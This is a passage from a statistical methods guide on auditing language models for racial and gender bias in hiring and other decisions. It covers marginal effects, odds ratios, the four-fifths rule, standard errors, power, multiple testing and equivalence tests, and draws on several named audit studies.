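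2. sets Black to 1 in every row and calculates them again;
3. subtracts the first prediction from the second in each row and averages the differences.

If race has several categories, the other race dummies must be 0 in both steps so that the comparison is with the reference group. Any interaction column that involves race must change with the dummy. For a continuous variable such as age, the usual formula averages b × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the rows, where pᵢ is the predicted probability for row i.

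Suppose a coefficient is 0.5 and an audit has three templates, with log-odds of −2, 0 and 3 for the reference group. The predicted probability rises from 11.9% to 18.2% in the first template, from 50.0% to 62.2% in the second and from 95.3% to 97.1% in the third. The AME is the average of these differences (6.3, 12.2 and 1.8 points), which is 6.8 points.

Some software instead reports the effect for an average case. Here the average log-odds are 0.33, and adding 0.5 raises the probability by 11.4 points. This is much more than the AME because the "average" template has a probability near 50%, where a given change in log-odds changes the probability most, while two of the three real templates have probabilities further from 50%. Auditors should say whether they report this effect or the AME.

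In a balanced audit with no other variables in the regression, the average marginal effect (AME) is the difference between the groups' rates, which for GPT-3.5-turbo is 2.12 percentage points. The AME is more useful when the regression includes templates or several attributes, or when the groups are unequal. A conditional logistic regression alone cannot produce it, because that method doesn't estimate the intercepts needed to predict probabilities.

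### Comparing coefficients across models and samples

Comparing coefficients between regressions, for instance to see whether a newer language model has a smaller racial gap than an older one, can mislead. Carina Mood (2010) explains why in *Logistic Regression: Why We Cannot Do What We Think We Can Do*. Logistic regression can be understood as a model of a hidden score that produces a yes when it is above zero. The score has no natural unit, so the method sets one by assuming that the unexplained part of the score has a variance of 3.29. When the regression explains more of the outcome, the unexplained part shrinks, but the method still assigns it a variance of 3.29, so all the coefficients have to grow to compensate.

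For a variable x₂ that affects the outcome and is unrelated to x₁, leaving x₂ out changes the coefficient of x₁ from β₁ to approximately

b₁ = β₁ × √(3.29 / (3.29 + β₂² Var(x₂)))

Mood checked this with 1,000 simulated datasets in which the true β₁ was 1.00 and x₂ had a variance of 1. Omitting x₂ reduced the average estimate to 0.95 when β₂ was 0.5, to 0.84 when it was 1 and to 0.61 when it was 2. In another artificial dataset, adding an unrelated variable raised an odds ratio from 1.87 to 2.73, while the AME barely changed, from 0.143 to 0.142. The effect for an average case rose from 0.157 to 0.251, so not every measure in percentage points is stable.

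In an audit, the template is usually the most important such variable. A logistic regression that accounts for differences between templates will give a larger race coefficient than one that ignores them, even when both use the same answers from a perfectly balanced design. Two teams could therefore correctly report odds ratios of 1.3 and 2.2 from identical data.

Mood therefore warns that odds ratios are doubtful measures of effect size and risky to compare between regressions with different variables or between different samples, groups or years. Norton and Dowd (2018), in *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models*, likewise advise against comparing odds ratios across models with different explanatory variables. They generally prefer AMEs, except for case-control data, in which researchers choose how many cases of each outcome to include. For example, if an auditor drew 500 approvals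 and 500 rejections from a company's logs, the 50% approval rate and any gap in percentage points would be artificial, but the odds ratio would still be usable.

The sociologist Paul Allison raised the problem of comparing groups in 1999 and proposed a test of whether a coefficient really differs between them. Mood explains that the test for a specific coefficient works only if at least one other coefficient is truly the same in both groups, which is often hard to justify. Richard Williams later showed that, in a related test, real differences in effects can show up as differences in unexplained variation.

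Maarten Buis (2015) defends odds ratios in *Why We Often Can Do What We Think We Can Do*, a reply to Mood. He argues that a probability is always an assessment based on certain information, so adding a variable produces a different probability rather than a better estimate of the same one, and the odds ratio should change with it. On this view, an odds ratio is meaningful as long as the author lists the variables in the model, and comparisons between groups are accurate descriptions too. But Buis agrees with Mood that coefficients from models with different sets of variables are not comparable.

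Two of the models in Gao and colleagues' study have the same percentage-point gap but different odds ratios. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered yes for only the Black name in 1,234 pairs and for only the White name in 985. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, the counts were 792 and 543. The difference is 249 pairs for both models, a gap of 1.04 points in favour of Black names. The matched-pair odds ratio, however, is 1.25 for DeepSeek and 1.46 for Qwen. DeepSeek's answers changed more often in both directions when the name changed, which brought its odds ratio closer to 1. Buis could reply that race is a better predictor of which candidate Qwen will favour when its answers differ. But the two models are equally biased for an employer who wants to know how many callbacks each group will lose.

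Omitted variables that are unrelated to the attributes don't change the sign of a coefficient, and they shrink all the coefficients in one regression by the same factor, so a reader can still see which attribute has the largest effect. If a coefficient gets smaller when the auditor adds a variable, the new variable must be correlated with the cue, because extra explanatory power alone would make the coefficient larger.

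To compare language models, the auditor should use the same prompts, names and regression for each and compare the AMEs. The prompts need to be the same because borderline cases produce larger AMEs than easy ones. When approval rates differ widely between models, a smaller AME may also reflect an approval rate so near 0% or 100% that it has little room to change, so the auditor should report the rates with the AMEs.

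Audits that use token probabilities mostly avoid the problem because they measure log-odds directly, in a fixed unit. In a balanced design, adding template terms to a linear regression on those log-odds doesn't change its coefficients.

### What the fourteen models showed

Gao and colleagues tested models that eight developers released between May 2023 and April 2026. Of the 13 models newer than GPT-3.5-turbo, nine favoured Black names by a statistically significant margin, although the evidence for two of those nine was weak. The other four showed no clear gap.

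The results for gender were similar. The researchers compared 48,048 pairs of men and women for each of 13 models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the other 12 models, ten favoured women by 0.18 to 5.80 points and two showed no clear gap.

The table shows some of these results on each scale, calculated from the published counts and rounded callback rates. Both odds ratios divide the favoured group's odds by the other group's, but the selection ratio divides the other group's rate by the favoured group's.

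| Model | Favoured group | Callback rate | Gap, points | Matched-pair odds ratio | Pooled odds ratio | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White | 91% | 2.12 | 2.15 | 1.30 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Black | 42% | 3.01 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Black | 53% | 0.67 | 1.83 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black | 44% | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Black | 49% | 1.04 | 1.46 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
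| Claude 3 Haiku | Women | 25% | 5.80 | 3.45 | 1.36 | 0.79 |

Among the models that favoured Black names, Llama 3.1 8B had the largest percentage-point gap, more than four times that of Google's Gemma 4. But Gemma's preference was stronger when measured by the matched-pair odds ratio. Gemma's answer depended on the name in only 547 pairs, compared with 3,643 for Llama, but it favoured the Black name in a larger share of them.

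The evidence that the bias changed direction between generations is weaker than the number of models suggests, because only one model is from 2023. Gao and colleagues hypothesise that developers' later training to make models behave acceptably first reversed the older bias and then moved models towards neutrality. They did not test this, which would require comparing versions of a model before and after that training. Release date cannot be the whole explanation, since two Llama models from July and November 2024 had gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points. The larger model had the smaller gap, but the two may differ in other ways.

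OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b has a callback rate of 13% in the race results and 45% in the gender results, while most of the other models have similar rates in both. The overall rate affects its pooled odds ratio and selection ratio, but not its percentage-point gap.

### The four-fifths rule and New York City's impact ratio

Under the *four-fifths rule* in the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978), federal agencies generally regard a selection procedure as having an adverse impact if any race, sex or ethnic group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The guidelines also allow agencies to act on a smaller difference if it is statistically and practically significant, and to disregard a larger one that is based on very few people.

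New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results, including an *impact ratio* for each group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the sample median. The auditor must report ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, although many readers will compare the figures with 0.8.

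A regression's reference category stays the same whatever the results, but the most selected group depends on them and can differ between models or from one year to the next. An auditor can still get impact ratios from a regression by predicting every group's approval rate, as for an AME, and dividing each rate by the highest.

A model can have a statistically significant coefficient and still pass the four-fifths rule, which requires a selection ratio of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap has a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, but its selection ratio is 0.98. On race, all fourteen models pass, including the ten with statistically significant gaps. Only Claude 3 Haiku fails, and only on gender. It approved about 22.1% of men and 27.9% of women, a ratio of 0.79. The same 5.8-point gap around a callback rate of 91% would have given a ratio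 of 0.94.

The four-fifths rule is more lenient when approval rates are high. If a tool approves 91% of its most selected group, another group's rate can fall to 72.8% before the ratio drops below 0.8, which is a gap of 18 points and an odds ratio of 3.8. If the top group's rate is 25%, a gap of just over 5 points is enough to fail the rule.

In small samples, a tool that treats everyone alike can fail the rule, because the highest rate is often high partly by luck. Suppose a tool approves 30% of every group in the long run and an auditor tests it on six groups of 50 people. On average, the highest rate will be about 38% and the lowest about 22%, a ratio of 0.57.

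As the National Law Review explains, American law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral practice harms one group more and no proof of intent is necessary. The four-fifths rule developed as a test for disparate impact, whereas a name-swapping audit is best at measuring unequal treatment of otherwise identical applicants. A ratio of 0.98 therefore does not rule out unequal treatment in the 953 pairs in which only the White name got a callback. Whether a court would see intent in a model's response to a name is a separate question.

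#### Their status in late 2026

The federal guidelines are close to repeal. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. No final vote had been reported by early December.

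Repeal would not end the legal risk for employers. The EEOC notes in its summary of the plan that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. Disparate-impact liability is also part of Title VII, so Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates. New York State has also written disparate-impact claims into its human rights law, as Paul, Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update January 2026* (2026) explains.

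Local Law 144 remains in force, but the city has enforced it poorly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025 and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. The city agency responsible has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

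## Standard errors, power and null results

### What varies when the answers do not

Gao and colleagues set GPT-3.5-turbo to choose its most probable answer every time, so rerunning the same prompts would give much the same answers. The confidence interval around their racial gap of 2.12 points (1.82 to 2.43) must therefore describe how much the gap might have varied if they had drawn other names and résumés of the same kind.

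Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in any test of a language model as a random sample from an unlimited population of similar questions. For an audit with n templates, each sent K times, the variance of the average result is

Var = (B + W/K) / n

where B is the variance between templates and W is the variance between repeated answers to the same template. Extra repeats reduce only W/K, while extra templates reduce everything. In Miller's example, which has yes-or-no answers and an even spread of difficulty, asking each question four times halves the variance, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

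Some auditors set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. This removes most of W but can increase B. If a model's probabilities of "yes" are spread evenly from 0 to 1, temperature zero turns each into 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Some randomness may remain. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, sent a locally run model three identical requests at temperature zero and got two different decisions.

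Whether to treat templates and names as random depends on the claim. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions, which has a wider confidence interval. An employer who uses one fixed prompt can ignore variation between templates, but a study concluding that a model favours Black names needs to account for variation among Black names it didn't test. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) cites a 1973 paper in which the psychologist Herbert Clark called this omission the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

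### Clustering and resampling by template

Suppose an auditor sends six templates to a model, each 1,000 times with Black names and 1,000 times with White names, and the model approves about half the cases. The gaps in approval rate in favour of Black names are +6, +4, −1, +5, −2 and +3 percentage points, an average of 2.5. A formula that treats all 12,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 points, so the average appears to be 2.7 standard errors from zero.

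That result holds only for these six templates. To generalise to other templates, the auditor should treat the six gaps as the data. Their standard deviation is 3.3 points, so the standard error of the average is 3.3/√6, or 1.3 points. The average is then 1.9 standard errors from zero, which is not significant with six values.

*Clustered standard errors* make the same correction inside a regression. They sum the errors within each template before squaring, so errors in the same direction reinforce each other. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. The correction can also make a standard error smaller. When every cue appears in every template, differences in difficulty between templates cancel out of the gap, but a formula that ignores the pairing still counts them as noise.

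Clustered standard errors are unreliable with only a few clusters. One alternative is the *bootstrap*. The auditor draws six templates at random from the original six, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers for each, and recalculates the gap. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the gaps form the confidence interval. With six templates, this interval too is only approximate.

A *sign-flip test* works better when there are few templates. If race has no effect, each template's gap is as likely to be positive as negative, so the auditor recalculates the average gap for all 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs. In the example, 10 of them give an average at least as far from zero as 2.5, so the p-value is 10/64, or 0.16. Even if all six gaps had the same sign, the p-value could not fall below 2/64, or 0.031. Because of this limit, no result from Young and Matthews's six pain cases could have remained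 significant after correction for comparing seven identities with a White man. Their conclusions therefore rest mainly on 50 cases that clinicians wrote for an earlier dataset, Q-Pain.

The same approach works for very large audits. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces about two billion data points to one average per entity before running any tests.

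### Random effects for templates and names

A mixed model can account for templates and names together:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ Black + uₜ + vₜ Black + wₙ

Here uₜ is the difficulty of template t, vₜ is the difference between its racial gap and the average gap, and wₙ is the effect of name n. The random effects are *crossed* because the same names appear in many templates. In the R package lme4, the formula is `yes ~ black + (1 + black | template) + (1 | name)`.

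Many audits include uₜ but leave out vₜ, which assumes that the racial gap is the same in every template. In the six-template example, leaving out vₜ would make the standard error too small again. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises adding terms like vₜ when a condition varies within items, unless the software then fails to find a stable solution.

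Clustered standard errors are often similar to those from a random-effects model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that the two can differ when answers are much more alike in some clusters than in others, because the random-effects model uses a single variance for all clusters. An auditor can calculate both and investigate any large difference.

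### The floor set by names

A name belongs to only one racial group, so differences between names don't cancel out the way differences between templates do. If the effects of names within a group have a standard deviation of s, and each group has N names, then names alone contribute

SE = √(s²/N + s²/N) = s√(2/N)

to the standard error of the gap between two groups. With s = 0.10 in log-odds and five names per group, this is 0.063, however many prompts the auditor runs. With fifty names per group it is 0.02.

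The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect that an audit has a given chance of detecting, usually 80%. For a test at the 5% level it is about 2.80 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for significance and 0.84 for power. The table shows the smallest minimum detectable effect an audit could achieve with unlimited prompts and s = 0.10.

| Names per group | Smallest possible standard error | Minimum detectable effect, log-odds | The same near a 50% approval rate |
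|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.28 | 7.0 points |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.18 | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.13 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 0.032 | 0.09 | 2.2 points |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.06 | 1.4 points |

The first rows are optimistic, because a test based on so few names needs a larger gap to reach significance. The largest difference between women and men in Havinga's audit of six decision models was 0.097. That audit stated gender directly. An audit that signalled gender with ten names per group would probably fail to detect a gap that size.

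Psychologists have the same problem when many participants respond to a few stimuli. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that adding participants to such an experiment raises power only up to a limit, which depends on the sample of stimuli and may be low.

One unusual name in the reference group can affect every coefficient. Young and Matthews used two names for White men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. Google's Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of the other seven identities 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's on average, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only White man, the audit would have seemed to show a general disadvantage for White men.

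### When a group always gets the same answer

Logistic regression has a different problem when an outcome never varies. In the persona-refusal study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B refused none of its 127,010 prompts. The table compares it with some of the other models, showing refusal rates for the offensive-text task and coefficients across all three tasks.

| Model | Refusal rate | Coefficient | Significant |
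|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 87.36% | 0 (reference) | – |
| Gemma 7B | 0.19% | −8.40 | Yes |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.10% | −9.32 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | −19.34 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19% | −19.34 | No |

Llama 3.2 3B refused about 47 prompts and differs significantly from the reference. Qwen2.5-32B refused none, so it is even further from the reference, but its coefficient is not significant.

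The cause is *separation*. Regression software looks for the coefficients that make the observed answers most probable. If a model never refuses, lowering its coefficient always makes those answers more probable, so no finite value is best. The software stops when further steps make almost no difference, which here was at −19.34. Because the fit barely changes around that point, the standard error is enormous and the coefficient is not significant on the usual test. The researchers describe their regression as regularised, which should prevent this, so the penalty was probably very weak.

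One of the published figures for Qwen2.5-7B in the last row is probably wrong. A model with some refusals should have a finite coefficient, as Gemma 7B does at the same refusal rate.

An auditor should not respond to separation by dropping the group, which may have the most extreme result in the study. Suppose a model refuses none of 150 independent prompts about one group and 30 of 150 about another. There are several better options:

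- *Firth's penalised likelihood* adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, a measure of how precisely the data fix the coefficients, to the log-likelihood. With a single group variable, this amounts to adding half a case to each of the four counts. The coefficient becomes log(0.5/150.5) − log(30.5/120.5), or −4.33. Intervals should come from the penalised likelihood itself, because the usual estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is still unreliable here.
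- A *prior* in a Bayesian regression makes extreme coefficients improbable. A normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.5, for instance, gives a 95% chance to odds ratios between 1/134 and 134. The estimate depends on the prior, so the auditor should report it and try another.
- *Exact methods* count the possible arrangements of the data. If group made no difference, the chance that all 30 refusals would fall in the same group is less than one in a billion. Exact logistic regression extends this to several variables but is slow on large datasets.
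- The raw rates, 0 of 150 and 30 of 150, belong in the report whichever method the auditor chooses. When an event never occurs in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit for its rate is about 3/n, or 2% here.

### Testing many groups at once

In a charitable-aid benchmark, the format of the question changed which groups models favoured. Vohra and Ravikiran (September 2026) tested whether this also happened in hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined 12 applications in each field with 40 full names, five for each combination of four races and two genders. Five models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it and ranked sets of four applications. The models were two open ones (Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B) and three closed ones (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra). The study used 40,726 requests, including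 further checks.

The researchers planned 36 contrasts. For each combination of three fields and three formats, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's. If no group differed and the tests were independent, about two of the 36 contrasts would still be significant at the 5% level on average, and the chance of at least one significant result would be 84%.

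Two corrections are common. *Holm's method* limits the chance of even one false positive. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/36 and treats every result up to the last one that passes as significant.

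Vohra and Ravikiran applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and none of the 36 contrasts remained significant. The lending ratings came close to significance. Black names scored 0.045 points higher than White names, with a 95% interval of 0.016 to 0.074, which implies a p-value of about 0.0024. As the smallest of the 36 p-values, it needed to be below 0.0014.

The number of significant results depends on which tests the auditor corrects together. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons across 24 configurations of 17 models, and none survived a correction over all of them. Six survived when they corrected separately within each configuration, set of cases, type of cue and outcome. All six showed higher pain ratings or more frequent offers of opioids for Black patients than for White men. Morla and colleagues found four significant results among 34, but would have found six under their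 original rule and three under a stricter correction. The auditor should therefore define the set of tests in advance. The library *evalci* (2026) corrects over every comparison the user runs, including those left out of the final report.

Comparing only the highest and lowest groups is also a form of multiple testing. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The ratio was about 2.4, which they read as substantial disparity. But with normally distributed noise, the average range of six values is 2.25 times the average range of two, even if the groups are identical. They now compare the spread across six groups with the spread expected from six draws of the model's noise.

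### What an audit could have detected

A non-significant result means little unless the audit could have detected an effect of a relevant size. The table gives the main contrasts between Black and White names from Vohra and Ravikiran. Positive values for ratings and decisions favour Black names.

| Outcome | Estimate [95% interval] | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring rating, points | +0.047 [0.002, 0.092] | 0.023 | 0.064 |
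| Lending rating, points | +0.045 [0.016, 0.074] | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Triage rating, points | +0.003 [−0.015, 0.021] | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| Hiring decision, percentage points | −0.2 [−0.5, 0.2] | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Hiring rank, positions | +0.03 [−0.15, 0.20] | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| Hiring rank with added data, positions | +0.008 [−0.044, 0.060] | 0.027 | 0.074 |

The decisions hardly depended on the names. Each racial group received 600 hiring decisions (12 applications, 10 name pairs and five models), so a gap of −0.2 percentage points is about one decision. But the small standard error applies only to these 12 applications, and a set with more borderline cases might show a larger gap.

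The first ranking test had much less power. The ranking gaps reported in the aid benchmark were at most 0.067 positions, about a quarter of the smallest gap this test could reliably detect. The researchers therefore collected 12,000 more ranked places. They disclosed that they decided this after seeing the first result, and they kept the new data out of the 36 planned contrasts.

It is better to calculate power before collecting data. Morla and colleagues simulated their whole test to estimate what their audit could detect and how large a later one should be. For a group effect half as large as the standard deviation of the noise between calls, 12 applications with two repeats gave a 33% chance of detection, and 24 with two repeats gave 66%. Using 50 applications with two repeats or 36 with three takes about the same number of requests, and both gave 97%. None of their four significant results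 had been significant with only the first 12 applications.

Low power also exaggerates the effects that do reach significance, because only large estimates pass the test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports biases of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. It found the smallest, of 1.5 to 2.2 points, only in experiments with larger samples or less strict corrections. The study may have missed smaller biases.

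### Putting a limit on the effect

An *equivalence test* checks whether an effect is smaller than a margin the auditor fixed in advance. It combines two one-sided tests, which check whether the effect is below the positive margin and above the negative margin. If both are significant at the 5% level, the auditor concludes that the effect is within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two margins.

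Vohra and Ravikiran used the aid benchmark's effects of 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions as margins. For hiring ratings, the upper end of the 90% interval was 0.084, just inside the margin (p = 0.029). For hiring ranks with the added data, the upper end was 0.052 (p = 0.013). The ratings in lending and triage also stayed inside the margin. The ranking tests in those two fields had minimum detectable effects of 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they neither detected nor excluded a gap of 0.067.

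An effect can be inside the margin and still differ from zero. The 95% interval for hiring ratings runs from 0.002 to 0.092, so without the correction for multiple tests, the result would count as a significant advantage for Black names, though smaller than the published one.

The conclusion depends heavily on the choice of margin. Young and Matthews found that every difference in pain ratings was within one point on a scale from 0 to 10, but they call that margin generous, so they also report the smallest margin that would cover every difference in the Q-Pain cases. This was 0.253 points for pain ratings and 16.3 percentage points for offers of an opioid, which is a much weaker assurance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) likewise reports the tightest margin its data support instead of choosing one. For a positive estimate, this margin is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors,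 and readers can judge whether it is small enough.

Adding disparities of known size to the data tests the whole procedure, including the code. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with the triage rankings, then estimated the disparities in the usual way.

| Planted gap | Recovered gap [95% interval] |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 [−0.12, 0.17] |
| 0.10 | 0.08 [−0.07, 0.22] |
| 0.25 | 0.19 [0.14, 0.25] |
| 0.50 | 0.48 [0.33, 0.62] |

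The estimates rise with the planted gaps, which is good evidence that the analysis works. But the estimates for the two smallest planted gaps were indistinguishable from zero, and the gaps in dispute are about that size. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore give more weight to the equivalence tests.

### A small advantage or none

Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their numbers also fit a small, consistent advantage for Black names in ratings. The uncorrected intervals for hiring and lending both exclude zero. The hiring estimate is positive in four of the five models, and it rises slightly when Gemini, the only model whose reasoning they could not switch off, is excluded. The lending result was not significant after correction, mainly because it was one of 36 tests. If they had planned only the three rating contrasts for Black names, its p-value of 0.0024 would easily have met the corrected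 threshold.

Other audits found differences in the same direction. In all four significant results from Morla and colleagues, White men's names had the lowest average score, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. Vohra and Ravikiran took their applications from the same public set as Morla and colleagues, so the two studies' results are not independent. The six differences in pain treatment that favoured Black patients came from different prompts, as did the gaps favouring Black names in most of the newer models Gao and colleagues tested.

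The triage ratings and the hiring decisions, however, show almost no advantage. When the researchers reran two models with reasoning switched on, the hiring estimate fell from +0.075 to +0.009. On balance, a small advantage in ratings seems more likely than none for these models with reasoning off. In hiring, it is equivalent to raising the rating of one Black applicant in 21 by one point.

A new audit could settle the question by making this contrast its only planned test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.047 points, it would need a standard error of about 0.017, which takes nearly twice as much data. The extra data should come from new applications and names, because repeating the same prompts would do little to reduce the uncertainty.

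### Two misleading intervals

An estimate can have a narrow confidence interval even when the comparison behind it is faulty. Vohra and Ravikiran found an apparent shift of 0.32 points against Black names when they reworded their hiring instructions, with an interval of −0.42 to −0.22. That result would have survived any correction for multiple tests, but it shrank to −0.01 once the regression compared the groups on the same applications.

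The fault was in how they had assigned names to applications. Suppose an auditor assigns 40 names in rotation to 12 applications. The first application gets names 1, 13, 25, 37, 9 and so on. Each of these numbers is one more than a multiple of four, because 40 and 12 are both divisible by four. If the list cycles through four races, every name on that application has the same race. Something similar happened here, and the Black names went to weaker applications. In the main audit, every name appeared on every application, so both groups' applications had the same average, 3.18.

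When the researchers reassigned the names so that each application had equal numbers from every group, the effect of the wording was only +0.01. An auditor can catch an uneven assignment early by comparing the average baseline score of the applications each group received.

The other misleading interval was too wide. After adding the extra hiring rankings, the researchers fitted a mixed model with a random effect for names. The interval was five times wider, even though the new data had four times as many sets of applications as the original sample. Each name has only one race, so the model can attribute a difference between groups to race or to the particular names. If it estimates a large variance for names, the race coefficient becomes very uncertain. If every name had its own dummy variable, the regression could not estimate a separate race coefficient.

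The researchers replaced the random effects with standard errors clustered by set of applications, and the interval then narrowed as the data grew. The new standard errors no longer allow for the chance that other names would give a different result. This probably matters little in this audit, since leaving out any one name pair changed no main contrast by more than 0.02. A simple check is to average the outcomes for each name and compare the 10 Black averages with the 10 White ones. The standard error of that comparison includes the variation between names, and the regression doesn't have to separate that variation from race.

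## How the setting of the audit changes its result

A confidence interval that allows for other names and applications still applies to only one kind of request. In early 2024, two teams used names to audit GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, among other models, and got opposite results. In *What's in a Name?*, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) asked for advice about a named person and found that the answers were most favourable for White men and least favourable for Black women. Gaebler and colleagues asked for ratings of job applicants, and the models generally rated women above men and minority applicants above White ones. The age of the models can hardly explain the difference, so the cause is probably the *setting*: the documents in the prompt, the task, the instructions and the form of the answer.

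### Real documents and added context

Gaebler and colleagues used long, realistic prompts, each containing a job description, a real applicant's résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers. They removed details that could contradict the assigned identity, such as mentions of a husband, and replaced each college with one of three large Texas universities chosen at random. When they asked the models for each applicant's race and gender, the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time in most cases.

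The researchers then varied the setting for GPT-3.5. They reworded the instructions four times, left out the interview transcripts, dropped a step in which the model summarised the candidate, moved the job from a diverse Texas district to a mostly White one in West Virginia, and told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. The general pattern held each time, and the estimates varied little more than sampling error would explain. This is good evidence of stability, but only for one old model and a narrow range of settings, since every variant included a real résumé and asked for a score from 1 to 5.

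Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction against bias could remove the gaps between groups in a bare hiring prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added company names, descriptions of company culture from public careers pages, and constraints such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, in models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the simple instructions no longer removed the gaps. As Keita and colleagues note, these gaps favoured Black and female candidates, as did those in the Texas applications.

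When added context widens the gap between groups, part of the increase could come from the change in approval rate alone. Suppose a Black name always adds 0.4 to the log-odds of an interview. The gap is 1.0 percentage point when the model approves 97% of candidates with White names, but 9.9 points when an instruction to be selective lowers that rate to 40%. An auditor should therefore compare gaps in log-odds as well as percentage points, and add one piece of context at a time.

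### Numbers that anchor the answer

Haim and colleagues wrote prompts for 14 situations, such as buying a car, making a salary offer or predicting an election, and gave each situation three levels of detail. The car prompt included no details, or the make, model and year, or all of these plus an estimated market value. They ran each of the 42 prompts 100 times with each of 40 names, which produced 168,000 answers.

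The estimated value, or a similar number such as a job candidate's previous salary, removed the gaps between names in most situations. Details without a number had inconsistent effects and sometimes widened the gaps. The effect seems to depend on whether the information nearly determines the answer.

Young and Matthews saw the same thing in medicine. In a pilot for their pain audit, each case included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10, and the model had to assess how severe the pain was. Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.2 3B repeated the patient's number every time, Gemma 3 12B did so in 83% of answers, and Ministral 3 14B did so in 61%. Three of the four models showed no difference between patients of different races and sexes. Young and Matthews removed the rating from the main study because a copied number cannot reveal a disparity.

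Whether the prompt should include a number such as a patient's rating or an applicant's previous pay depends on the intended use. If an application always receives the patient's rating, a prompt without it leaves the model more room for bias than it would have in use. But an audit that gives every patient or applicant the same number cannot detect bias in the number itself. For example, a model that bases its salary offers on previous pay would pass this audit, but its offers to real applicants would repeat any earlier pay discrimination.

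### One at a time or side by side

An application can rate people separately or compare them directly. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), the charitable-aid benchmark from the previous section, tests both. Models see appeals for money either singly or together, and rate them, rank them or allocate dollars. They favoured ethnic minority claimants when they rated appeals individually, but penalised some groups when they ranked appeals side by side.

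Ranking could produce such a reversal in two ways. A model can give four equally deserving people the same rating, but a ranking forces it to put one of them last, so a preference too weak to change a rating can still decide the order. Presenting the claimants side by side also makes their differences more obvious. The reversal does not seem to be general, since Vohra and Ravikiran did not find it in hiring, lending or triage. An auditor should test the format that the application uses, or both formats if, for example, the application scores all applicants and then ranks a shortlist.

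### The wording of the job advertisement

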